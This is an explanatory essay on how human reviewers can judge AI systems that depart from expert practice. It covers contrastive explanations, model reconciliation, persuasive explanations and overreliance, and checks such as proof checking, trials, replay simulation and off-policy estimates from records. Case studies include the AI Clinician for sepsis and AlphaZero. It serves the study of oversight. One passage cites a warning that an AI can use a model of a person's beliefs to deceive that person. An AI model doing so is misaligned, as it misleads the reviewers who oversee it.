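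In the paper's example, Natalie is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, while the human model predicts that most people would choose resistance training. The numbers below are invented, but they lead to the explanation participants read. A match of 1 means the exercise fully meets the need, and −1 means it doesn't meet it at all.

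| Feature | Weight | Match, pilates | Match, resistance training | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building muscle | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Flexibility | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | +3.0 |
| Indoors | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to +1.5, so pilates scores higher. According to the explanation, resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility. GPT-4 received the two exercises and the features on which they differed, so it only had to add small facts, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles. The paper's first author checked the explanations and found that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors. A one-sided explanation of the same advice also mentioned that pilates suits Natalie's fitness and takes place indoors in a group.

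Both halves of the subtraction use the AI's weights, so if the AI overrates flexibility, the explanation will overstate its importance. The value gap has the same weakness. A flagging system could repeat the subtraction with weights fitted to experts' choices. If experts gave building muscle a weight of 3, the total would be −1.5 and resistance training would score higher. The reviewer would then know that the AI and the experts disagree about how much muscle matters for Natalie, which is easier to judge than a general dispute about exercise.

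Many earlier methods use the AI's own second choice as the foil. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), for example, takes the outcomes an agent expects from its best action and subtracts those it expects from its second-best. Buçinca and colleagues found that the AI's second choice matched the foil from their human model only 63% of the time. An explanation of a flag should use the expert model's prediction as the foil, since the AI may have ranked the experts' usual choice third or lower.

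### People learned more but followed wrong advice as often

The experiment had 628 lay participants. They answered five questions alone, then 14 questions in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on 10 of the 14 questions, or 71.4%. People without help usually got about 30% right.

| Condition | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
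|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |

The paper adjusts these figures for how well participants did on the first five questions. People learned significantly more from contrast with a predicted foil than from a one-sided explanation. The advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise from the list met some of the person's needs. During the 14 questions, participants with predicted foils were about as accurate as those with one-sided explanations (56% and 58%).

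The gain was uneven. Among participants who saw predicted foils, those who scored high on a test of willingness to consider other views got 52% right afterwards, and the rest got 42%. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, so asking reviewers whether explanations have improved their judgement would be a poor test.

Overreliance did not fall. When the AI was wrong, participants who had its advice answered 14% of questions correctly, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions. This result needs an explanation because other researchers had found that giving people a second option can reduce overreliance.

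The most likely one is in how the team produced the AI's errors. To make an error believable, they had the AI recommend the wrong answer that the human model ranked highest, and they used the second-ranked wrong answer as the foil. Participants had to compare two wrong exercises, with a text explaining why the AI's was better, and the right exercise appeared only in the list of seven options. Many people would also have chosen the AI's wrong answers anyway, which probably raised the measured overreliance.

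### When the foil is an expert's choice

A flag would often show the reviewer the right answer, because the foil is correct when the AI makes an unusual error on a case that experts usually get right. This might reduce overreliance, but the experiment didn't test that, because its foil was never the right answer. When the human model's top answer was correct, the team used the model's second choice as the foil. Buçinca and colleagues say that future work should test a foil that is better than the AI's choice.

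The wording would also have to change. Their explanations present the foil as a likely misconception, which was reasonable because it came from lay people who were right 30% of the time. A flag contrasts the AI's choice with an expert's, and the expert may be right, so the text should explain the difference without implying that the AI's answer is better.

Showing a foil also made participants more likely to pick it when they rejected the AI's choice, and they picked random foils about as often as predicted ones. A reviewer who doubts the AI may accept the expert model's suggestion without considering a third option. This matters most when the expert model has little evidence, which is another reason to leave the foil out of a notice that there is no expert evidence.

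The closest test with experts comes from shipping. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that steers a ship away from collisions. The system gives each possible route penalties for collision risk, breaking navigation rules, and changing speed or course, then proposes the route with the lowest total. The explanation compares this route with the original one and with a hand-picked alternative, such as a turn in the other direction. For each comparison, it names the penalty on which the proposed route has the biggest advantage.

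Four experienced deck officers each watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre, which they did in 12 of 16 cases. Three of the four rejections came in one encounter with several ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose an alternative that breaks a navigation rule. Comparing the drawbacks of each manoeuvre could not have settled this disagreement, because the system had no way to negotiate with another ship.

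The officers rated the explanations as useful, especially for understanding the system's reasoning, but were less sure they were enough for deciding whether to accept a manoeuvre. The explanations also added to their workload. One officer ignored them in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another pointed out that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so a slower route was not a useful alternative. A model of expert choices could have picked a more realistic one. With four participants and no group without explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations improved the officers' decisions.

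Contrast can also make an explanation harder to follow. Narayanan and colleagues had people predict an agent's moves in a maze from a diagram of its policy. The complete diagrams showed every move, while the contrastive ones used the label "same as Alice" wherever the agent moved like Alice, a player whose simple rule participants had memorised. The 51 people who passed the practice questions never did significantly better with the contrastive diagrams, even when those were much smaller. They answered faster with the complete diagram when both diagrams were large or when the complete one was smaller, possibly because they didn't have to keep Alice's rule in mind.

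This test involved learning a whole policy, whereas a flag concerns one decision. But it suggests that a flag should state the expert's likely choice in full instead of relying on the reviewer to remember standard practice. Contrastive explanations did better in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), where they were significantly shorter than full ones and participants reported more trust, better understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. That extra confidence helps oversight only when the system is correct.

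### Contrasting the outcomes of two policies

A single action in a long plan may have no obvious merit of its own. A robot that turns left has a reason only because of where the turn leads. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, therefore compare what would happen under each course of action. Their agent crosses a small grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. The method answers in three steps:

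1. Turn the question into a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's values for the actions the user named.
2. Simulate both policies from the current position.
3. Translate the results into terms the user knows, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster", and report the differences.

An explanation can report only the outcomes unique to the agent's policy, or it can also report those unique to the foil. Suppose the agent's choice, drug C, would get a patient home two days earlier, while the foil, drug A, would carry a lower risk of bleeding. The first kind of explanation would mention the earlier discharge but omit the difference in bleeding risk, and a reviewer needs to know both.

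The user's bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the starting point, so the foil policy gradually becomes the agent's own again. With an expert model, a designer can also follow the expert's policy to the end of the simulation, which may change the answer. For example, a doctor who delays a drug may plan to examine the patient every hour. If the simulation follows the doctor for one step and then follows an AI that doesn't order those examinations, the delay will look more dangerous than it is.

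In a survey of 82 people, van der Waa and colleagues found that participants preferred explanations of a whole policy to explanations of single actions, and preferred ample information to little. The survey measured only preferences. It also used a simple grid, so participants may have found the reason for a single move too obvious to need explaining.

Two competent policies can also differ because they want different things. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate such differences from gaps in ability. Their example is a car that has to merge into a lane where another car is driving. A cautious policy merges behind the other car, and a faster one speeds up and merges in front. Like Amitai and Amir's disagreement clips, the method finds a point where the policies differ and lets each continue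 alone for a few steps. It counts the disagreement as one of preference if three conditions hold:

- On average, the two policies strongly favour their own actions.
- They give the starting situation similar values.
- After those few steps, each policy values the situation it has reached about as highly as the other values its own.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and both policies rate the start at 0.8. If the cautious policy then rates its position at 0.90 and the fast one rates its own at 0.88, they have different preferences. If the fast one rates its position at only 0.5, it is probably the worse driver. The method collects all the preference disagreements and tests which features of the final situations differ significantly. The explanation might then be that one policy prefers to end up at a higher speed.

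Telling a reviewer that the AI and experts are making different trade-offs would help them decide which trade-off the hospital or the passenger wants. But the test relies on each policy's own estimate of how good its result is. If an AI is heading for a disaster but rates its position highly, the test will classify its error as a different preference.

### Telling the reviewer what is missing

Sometimes the AI's plan looks odd only because the reviewer doesn't know something. Model reconciliation supplies the missing facts. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) start from a robot and a person who have different models of the world. They define an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model, and call it complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model.

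The setting is a search-and-rescue mission in which a robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside follows on a map from before the disaster. Suppose the map shows a short route down corridor 1, but rubble blocks it, so the robot takes a longer route through corridor 3. The robot also knows of ten other changes to the building. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections to the commander's map that makes the robot's plan the best one on that map. In this example, the explanation may only need to include the fact that corridor 1 is blocked.

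The smallest set of facts can stop being a valid explanation once the robot explains something else. Suppose corridor 2, which appears blocked on the commander's map, is now open at the near end but blocked further along. If the robot mentions the opening while explaining another plan, the commander may conclude that corridor 2 was the better route. *Minimally monotonic explanations* avoid this by including enough facts to stay valid whatever the robot explains next. A reviewer who sees many flags about the same patient would need this kind of explanation.

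In one of their studies, Chakraborti and colleagues had 22 participants play the robot and mark corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve had to show only that the plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Participants were more convinced that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added written comparisons with other routes.

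In the other study, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one, and 5 points were deducted when they asked for an explanation. Those who asked were right in the great majority of cases, and most participants said they had come to trust the robot more. They asked less often when the robot followed the plan their map suggested, but still asked about a third of the time.

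The study also measured what the robot gives up by doing what people expect:

| Plan | Average number of facts to explain | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | none | 16 |

Two or three facts therefore cut the cost by about two thirds. But the robot's map was always right. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable plan, but the study included no such plan. The study therefore shows that people can follow a true explanation of a good plan, but not whether they would notice a bad one.

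Comparing the AI's plan with the expert's likely choice can make a flag's explanation even shorter. The AI only has to show that its plan is better than that choice, the foil, so it can leave out facts about other routes. The reviewer should check each fact the AI gives. For example, the commander may know that a crew cleared corridor 1 ten minutes ago, in which case the robot's map needs correcting.

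Disagreements can be about facts or judgements. In the cake example, the owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cold. The owner may also know both and still think that a cake doesn't belong outside. In that case, more information won't resolve the disagreement, and the robot should change its behavior. An explanation that separates facts from judgements would help a reviewer see which kind of disagreement a flag involves.

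### When an explanation persuades

All these methods start from the AI's choice and look for reasons to support it, which they will nearly always find. In the shipping system, the proposed route has the lowest total cost, so unless the totals are equal, at least one of its separate costs must be lower than the foil's, even when the system has misjudged the situation. Finding a reason is therefore no evidence that a departure is sound, but a well-written reason may still convince the reviewer. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an AI can also use a model of what a person believes to deceive that person.

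Experiments on AI advice give this worry some support, though they tested ordinary recommendations instead of flags. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026), 320 people predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

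*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a somewhat better balance. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People correctly overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations helped overall because they increased agreement with an AI that was usually right. They would help a reviewer of flags less, because most of the benefit of a flag comes from overriding the AI when it is wrong.

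Advice can change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. They measured each person's *criterion*, which is higher for people who need more evidence before saying yes. Compared with people who had no AI, those who received a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also received an explanation had one 0.34 lower. Greater knowledge of the task did not protect people from this shift.

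By a rough calculation, the larger shift would lead people to accept more real themes but also nearly twice as many false ones. Suppose they can tell real themes from false ones moderately well (a sensitivity of 1 in signal detection theory). At the study's baseline criterion of 1.16, they would accept 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. With the criterion 0.34 lower, they would accept 37% and 9%.

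One reply to the objection is to include the foil's advantages in the explanation. Buçinca's explanations opened with them, such as that resistance training may build more muscle. But overreliance stayed at 58%, so a short concession may not be enough, at least when both options are wrong. Asking people to commit to an answer first didn't help either, although it had reduced overreliance in earlier studies with one-sided explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at the participant's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit.

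A stronger reply makes the full case for each option. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which a language model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced overreliance on the model's wrong answers. Miller goes further by proposing *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each option and makes no recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a version for skin conditions that rules out unlikely diagnoses, then lists the evidence for and against each remaining one.

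Benk and Miller's results suggest that leaving out the recommendation matters. People who explored the evidence without one kept about the same criterion as people who had no AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation. When people got both the recommendation and the tools for exploring, their criterion fell by 0.21, about as much as with the recommendation alone. A flag normally reveals what the AI chose, so adding the case for the expert's likely choice may come too late. A designer could present both options and reveal which is the AI's only after the reviewer has formed a view, but none of these studies tested that.

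Giving both cases has a drawback of its own. A language model can write two equally fluent paragraphs even when one option is far better, which could make a plain error look like a close call. Short points that the reviewer can check are safer than prose. For the patient with the infection, the explanation might look like this:

| | Drug A | Drug C |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choices in 640 similar cases | 590 | 11 |
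| In its favour | Shorter course of treatment | No interaction with warfarin |
| Against it | Raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | Two more days of treatment |
| What to check | Could the patient's warfarin dose be lowered? | Is the patient still taking warfarin? |

The last row matters most because it gives the reviewer something to do besides decide which case sounds better. For example, if the patient stopped taking warfarin last month, the AI's reason for avoiding drug A no longer applies.

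## Telling a better idea from a mistake

An explanation may show the reviewer why the AI preferred drug C, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the AI was right. Comparing its choice with expert practice can't settle this, because that comparison raised the flag. The reviewer needs other evidence, and the table lists the main kinds from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What it needs | How it can mislead |
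|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | An exact statement of what counts as correct | The statement may differ from what people want |
| Randomised trial | Many similar cases, and time | A good average can hide patients who did worse |
| Simulation of both choices | A simulator, or a system that can return to an earlier state | The simulator may be wrong |
| Estimate from past records | Cases in which experts made the AI's choice | Those cases may have differed from the rest |
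| Expert opinion | An expert with time to look | Experts may share an error or reject an unfamiliar good idea |

A reviewer with ten minutes may have only an expert's opinion to go on, while a hospital that sees the AI depart from expert practice in the same way every week can arrange a trial. Reviewers should therefore be willing to revise early verdicts when a stronger check shows they were wrong.

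### When a computer can check the answer

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a proof can pass whether or not it resembles an expert's work. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find good approximate solutions to optimisation problems. The release included a version for Lean, a proof checker. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. An expert model trained on earlier papers would probably have flagged the construction as a departure from expert practice. The flag would have been accurate, but it would have given no reason to doubt the theorem once the proof had passed Lean's check.

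People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. A program can be proven never to crash and still refund the wrong customer. Most decisions have no formal statement to check. Nobody can write down in logic what makes drug C right for a patient, though a checker could confirm the dose stays below a fixed limit.

### Trying both choices

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to either the AI's recommendation or usual care. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. But a trial can't test a recommendation that the AI makes only once, for one patient.

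Simulation can judge a single choice if the system can return to the moment before it. *ReplayRCA* does this in its simulated back office. It restores the exact state before a chosen step, puts in a replacement action and lets the agent finish the task five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action:

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

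The second set of runs serves as a control. Without it, developers would attribute some recoveries to the replacement that would have happened anyway. To judge a flag, a developer could use the expert's likely choice as the replacement. A positive score would then count against the AI's departure, and a negative score would support it.

Five runs of each choice are enough to detect only decisive mistakes. If one choice succeeds 50% of the time and the other 70%, a developer would need about 90 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A failed replacement also doesn't show that the original action was right. In five of the 62 failed runs, none of the 13 models tested could repair the run with a single action.

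Hospitals cannot return a patient to an earlier condition to try a different treatment. Medical simulations instead rely on a model of how patients respond. Developers usually fit this model to past records, so the simulations have the same weaknesses as those records.

### Estimating from past records

Suppose a hospital wants to know how its patients would have fared under an AI's policy. It can look for past patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done. *Importance weighting* counts each of these patients more heavily the less likely the doctors were to act that way. For a course of treatment with T decisions, the weight is

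w = [P_AI(a₁|s₁) / P_E(a₁|s₁)] × … × [P_AI(a_T|s_T) / P_E(a_T|s_T)]

Here P_E is the doctors' policy, estimated from the same records. The estimated value of the AI's policy is the weighted average of the outcomes:

estimated value = Σ (w × outcome) / Σ w

If doctors choose drug A 90% of the time and drug B 10%, and the AI always chooses B, each patient who got B has a weight of 10 and each who got A has a weight of 0. The estimate is fair only if the recorded facts account for why some patients got B. If doctors gave B mainly to patients who looked ill, and this wasn't recorded, B will seem worse than it is.

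A second problem is that with each further decision, fewer patients' treatment courses match what the AI would have done. Suppose that at each decision the AI chooses an action that clinicians take in 1% of similar cases. The table shows how many matching courses a hospital could expect among 79,073 admissions, the number researchers used to test the AI Clinician.

| Such decisions in a row | Share of courses that match | Expected matches | Weight of each match |
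|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 791 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1,000,000 |

With three such decisions, the records probably contain no match. If there is one, it gets so much weight that the estimate mostly reflects whether that patient lived. Even if clinicians agree with the AI half the time at each of 14 decisions, only about five of the 79,073 courses match throughout.

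When an AI always takes its preferred action, the weight of a matching course is 2 raised to the power of the course's total surprisal. As the surprisal score used to flag departures rises, the records therefore provide less evidence for judging them.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a system to choose the doses. It learned from a database of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital:

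1. Divide up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. Sort the patient's condition at each step, described by 48 variables, into one of 750 states.
2. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, including none, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. Count how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.
4. Award 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and deduct 100 if not, then calculate which action in each state has the highest expected score.

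The team built 500 versions from different samples of the data, chose the one with the best worst-case estimate, and tested it on the 79,073 admissions from other US hospitals.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the test data, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI would have given them 30%. Doctors' doses were very close to the AI's recommendations 58% of the time for vasopressors and 36% of the time for fluids.

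Using importance weighting, the paper estimated the value of the AI's policy at 84.5 points and the doctors' at 56.9. It also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI's. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* publicly reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time.

The AI's score of 84.5 is suspiciously high. The calculation discounts the final score by 1% per step, so a patient who survives a typical course of 14 steps adds about 87 points. By that rough conversion, the doctors' 56.9 implies that 17% of patients die, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. The AI's 84.5 implies that fewer than 2% would die. A flaw in the estimate is more likely than such a large improvement from adjusting two treatments.

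In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed another odd result in the paper. A policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that that policy is scored only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician couldn't have scored well for this reason, because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

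The reply explains the odd result but also concedes that a policy's score can depend on which patients' treatment happens to match it. The AI preferred vasopressors, so its score didn't benefit in exactly the same way as the no-drug policy's, but the patients whose treatment matched the AI's choices may still have been less sick than the rest.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that the method ignores the hardest cases. When a patient dies despite correct treatment, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts in evaluating the AI if it would have chosen a different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that little can be inferred where the AI's policy differs from the doctors', whichever was right. Both sides therefore accept that the records are weakest as evidence about the AI's departures from what doctors did, which were the reason for building it.

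The remaining objections are more evenly balanced:

- **Four-hour steps.** A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step. The average for that step may look normal, so the AI could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours is coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.
- **Rewarding only survival.** Jeter and colleagues wanted the AI to earn points for restoring blood pressure as well. The reply pointed to trials that found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and to evidence that chasing such numbers can harm patients.
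- **The test data.** Only about 2% of the original database reached the final analysis. The team had excluded hospitals with incomplete records, which is reasonable but makes it harder to know which patients the result applies to.
- **A failed reproduction.** Jeter's team built its own version, which left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours. This is weak evidence, because they used a different model and only patients who had received both treatments.

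The claim about matching doses is also weaker than it sounds. Sicker patients tend to get unusual doses, and they die more often whatever the AI would have recommended. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that the analysis averaged each patient's dose differences. A patient who got a litre more fluid than the AI recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

They mainly defended the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They added that it doesn't recommend actions that doctors almost never take. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action, but in the other 237, 5% or fewer had.

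### Inspecting the strangest recommendations

Those rare recommendations turned out to be a good place to look for errors. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for two kinds of case. In the first, the AI recommended much more aggressive treatment than doctors gave, using an action that doctors had chosen at most 1% of the time. In the second, the AI's model of patients predicted far better outcomes than occurred. The researchers used the model to simulate the patient's course under the AI's policy, then reviewed it alongside the real course and medical notes from a clinician's point of view.

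The first search works much like a flagging system, with doctors' recorded choices as the expert model. But the team wanted to find faults in the design of the model that made the recommendations, rather than judge each recommendation.

One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had given similar patients about 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The AI recommended 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor, although this patient had already shown signs of fluid in the lungs. Another patient, who had advanced lung cancer, had died of respiratory failure. The model predicted survival in all five simulations, even though adjusting fluids and vasopressors does not treat a tumour.

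Ji and colleagues then checked the whole dataset and found three flaws:

1. **The model expected patients to leave too early.** The original team had cut off each record after 20 steps and entered the patient's 90-day outcome there, as if treatment had ended. The model doesn't know which step a patient has reached, so it treated these artificial endings as something that could happen at any time.
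2. **The AI preferred high vasopressor doses supported by very few cases.** Among the 100 states where its choice was rarest, doctors had made that choice 6.4 times per state on average, compared with 154.5 times for their most common choice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of those states. The AI recommended one in 87, often at a high dose.
3. **The model expected patients to go home while still on vasopressors.** This was true of 52.8% of simulated patients who were discharged and survived, but only 4.9% of the real ones. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge.

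The bypass patient's case shows how the second flaw arises. Doctors had given the AI's chosen treatment to only six patients in that state, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the usual treatment, 148 survived, or 92%, so the AI rated the rare treatment as better. But if the rare treatment made no difference, all six would still survive about 60% of the time.

An earlier check had missed the first flaw. In their reply to Jeter, Komorowski and colleagues showed that simulated courses lasted 14.51 steps on average and real ones 14.42. Ji's team compared the whole distribution of lengths and found far too many short courses in the simulations. Matching averages are therefore poor evidence that a simulator can be used to judge an unusual decision.

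Trajectory inspection is good at exposing errors, but it can't confirm an improvement. It starts from cases that look wrong to a clinician, and a better treatment might look just as wrong. Its conclusions about the AI Clinician are convincing because the sample sizes and discharge figures support them, and they would be less convincing if based only on a clinician's surprise.

### When to start vasopressin

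A more recent system avoids some of these problems by making a simpler decision. Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine. They may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but no trial has established the best time to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with blood pressure and other short-term signs. Jeter and colleagues had wanted both the hourly steps and the short-term rewards in the AI Clinician.

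The model's rule differed widely from what doctors did. Among 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, it would have started vasopressin in 87%, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started at a lower median dose of norepinephrine, 0.20 instead of 0.37 µg/kg/min. When doctors' actions agreed with the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting when norepinephrine exceeded a fixed dose, had worse results than the doctors' decisions.

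The finding is promising but fragile. Of 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. The records left out the source of the infection and how quickly doctors brought it under control, either of which could plausibly be such a factor.

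Other evidence is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes another observational analysis in which starting vasopressin within six hours was associated with 31% lower odds of death. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from SCCM, a society of critical-care specialists, concludes from a large observational study that the severity of the shock matters more than any fixed time limit. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the vasopressin study, notes that earlier randomised trials of the drug found no significant reduction in deaths, but those trials tested the drug itself rather than this rule for when to start it.

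Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show that the model makes these decisions better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. If the rule cuts the odds of death by 19%, a trial would need roughly 3,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to put the model into real clinical settings before expanding nationally. Randomising which patients or hospitals get it first would be far more informative than introducing it without randomisation.

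### Teaching experts the unfamiliar idea

Expert opinion is the weakest check partly because experts judge an unfamiliar idea by familiar standards, as the commentators did with move 37. They may judge it better once they have studied it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether grandmasters could learn chess ideas found in AlphaZero but seemingly missing from human games.

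The researchers defined a concept as a pattern in AlphaZero's internal activity that was stronger along the line of play it chose than along lines it rejected. They then applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if it was new, meaning that AlphaZero's games accounted for the pattern better than human games did, and removed 27.1% of the rest.

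Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king, which later justified giving up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmasters called some of the ideas "not natural" but also praised them as clever.

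The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it is only a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves. A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero, and they might have improved just as much if the grandmasters had been learning a consistent bad habit. In chess, AlphaZero's strength gives good reason to trust most of its moves, but a hospital would need evidence from patients before teaching its doctors an AI's unusual prescriptions.

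A reviewer should look at several examples of a recurring departure, and at what the AI predicts will happen next, before rejecting it. If an expert still can't see the point after that, their verdict is more informative than a reaction to a single case.

### Learning from the verdicts

Each time a reviewer overrides the AI, the developer gains a possible training example. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a framework for using clinicians' overrides this way. They warn that an override can have five different causes, each calling for a different response:

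| Why the clinician overrode the AI | What to change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knew something missing from the file | The information the AI receives |
| The clinician judged the same facts differently | The AI's estimate of which action is better |
| There was no time or staff to follow the advice | Nothing, and leave the case out of training |
| A local protocol required something else | The AI's description of the setting |
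| The clinician lacked the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support on offer |

Only the second cause reflects on the AI's judgement. Clinicians don't label their overrides by cause, so the system has to infer the cause from patterns.

The last cause can teach the AI the wrong lesson. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start a recommended heart drug because they have never prescribed it, while 15 experienced ones accept. A system that counts every response equally will learn that the drug is a bad choice. Singh and colleagues call this *suppression bias*. Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians:

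P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

Here r is the AI's recommendation, a′ is the clinician's alternative, and R is the estimated value of each. The function σ turns the difference between those values into a probability, and κ is the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1. Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 3.5, and κ is 0.2 for the inexperienced clinicians and 0.9 for the experienced ones. If we treat β as a simple voting weight, the 35 refusals count for 42 and the 15 acceptances for about 55, so the drug stays on the list.

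But the system infers clinicians' skill from how well its current estimate of R predicts their choices, so a clinician who correctly overrides the AI's mistakes could look unskilled and lose influence. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose rejecting any model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. That check has the same problems as the sepsis records. The team has not yet reported tests of the framework's predictions.

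Skilled clinicians can also make the same mistake, and the weighting then strengthens it. Singh and colleagues call this *amplification bias*. The risk is serious for good departures because few experts would support them.

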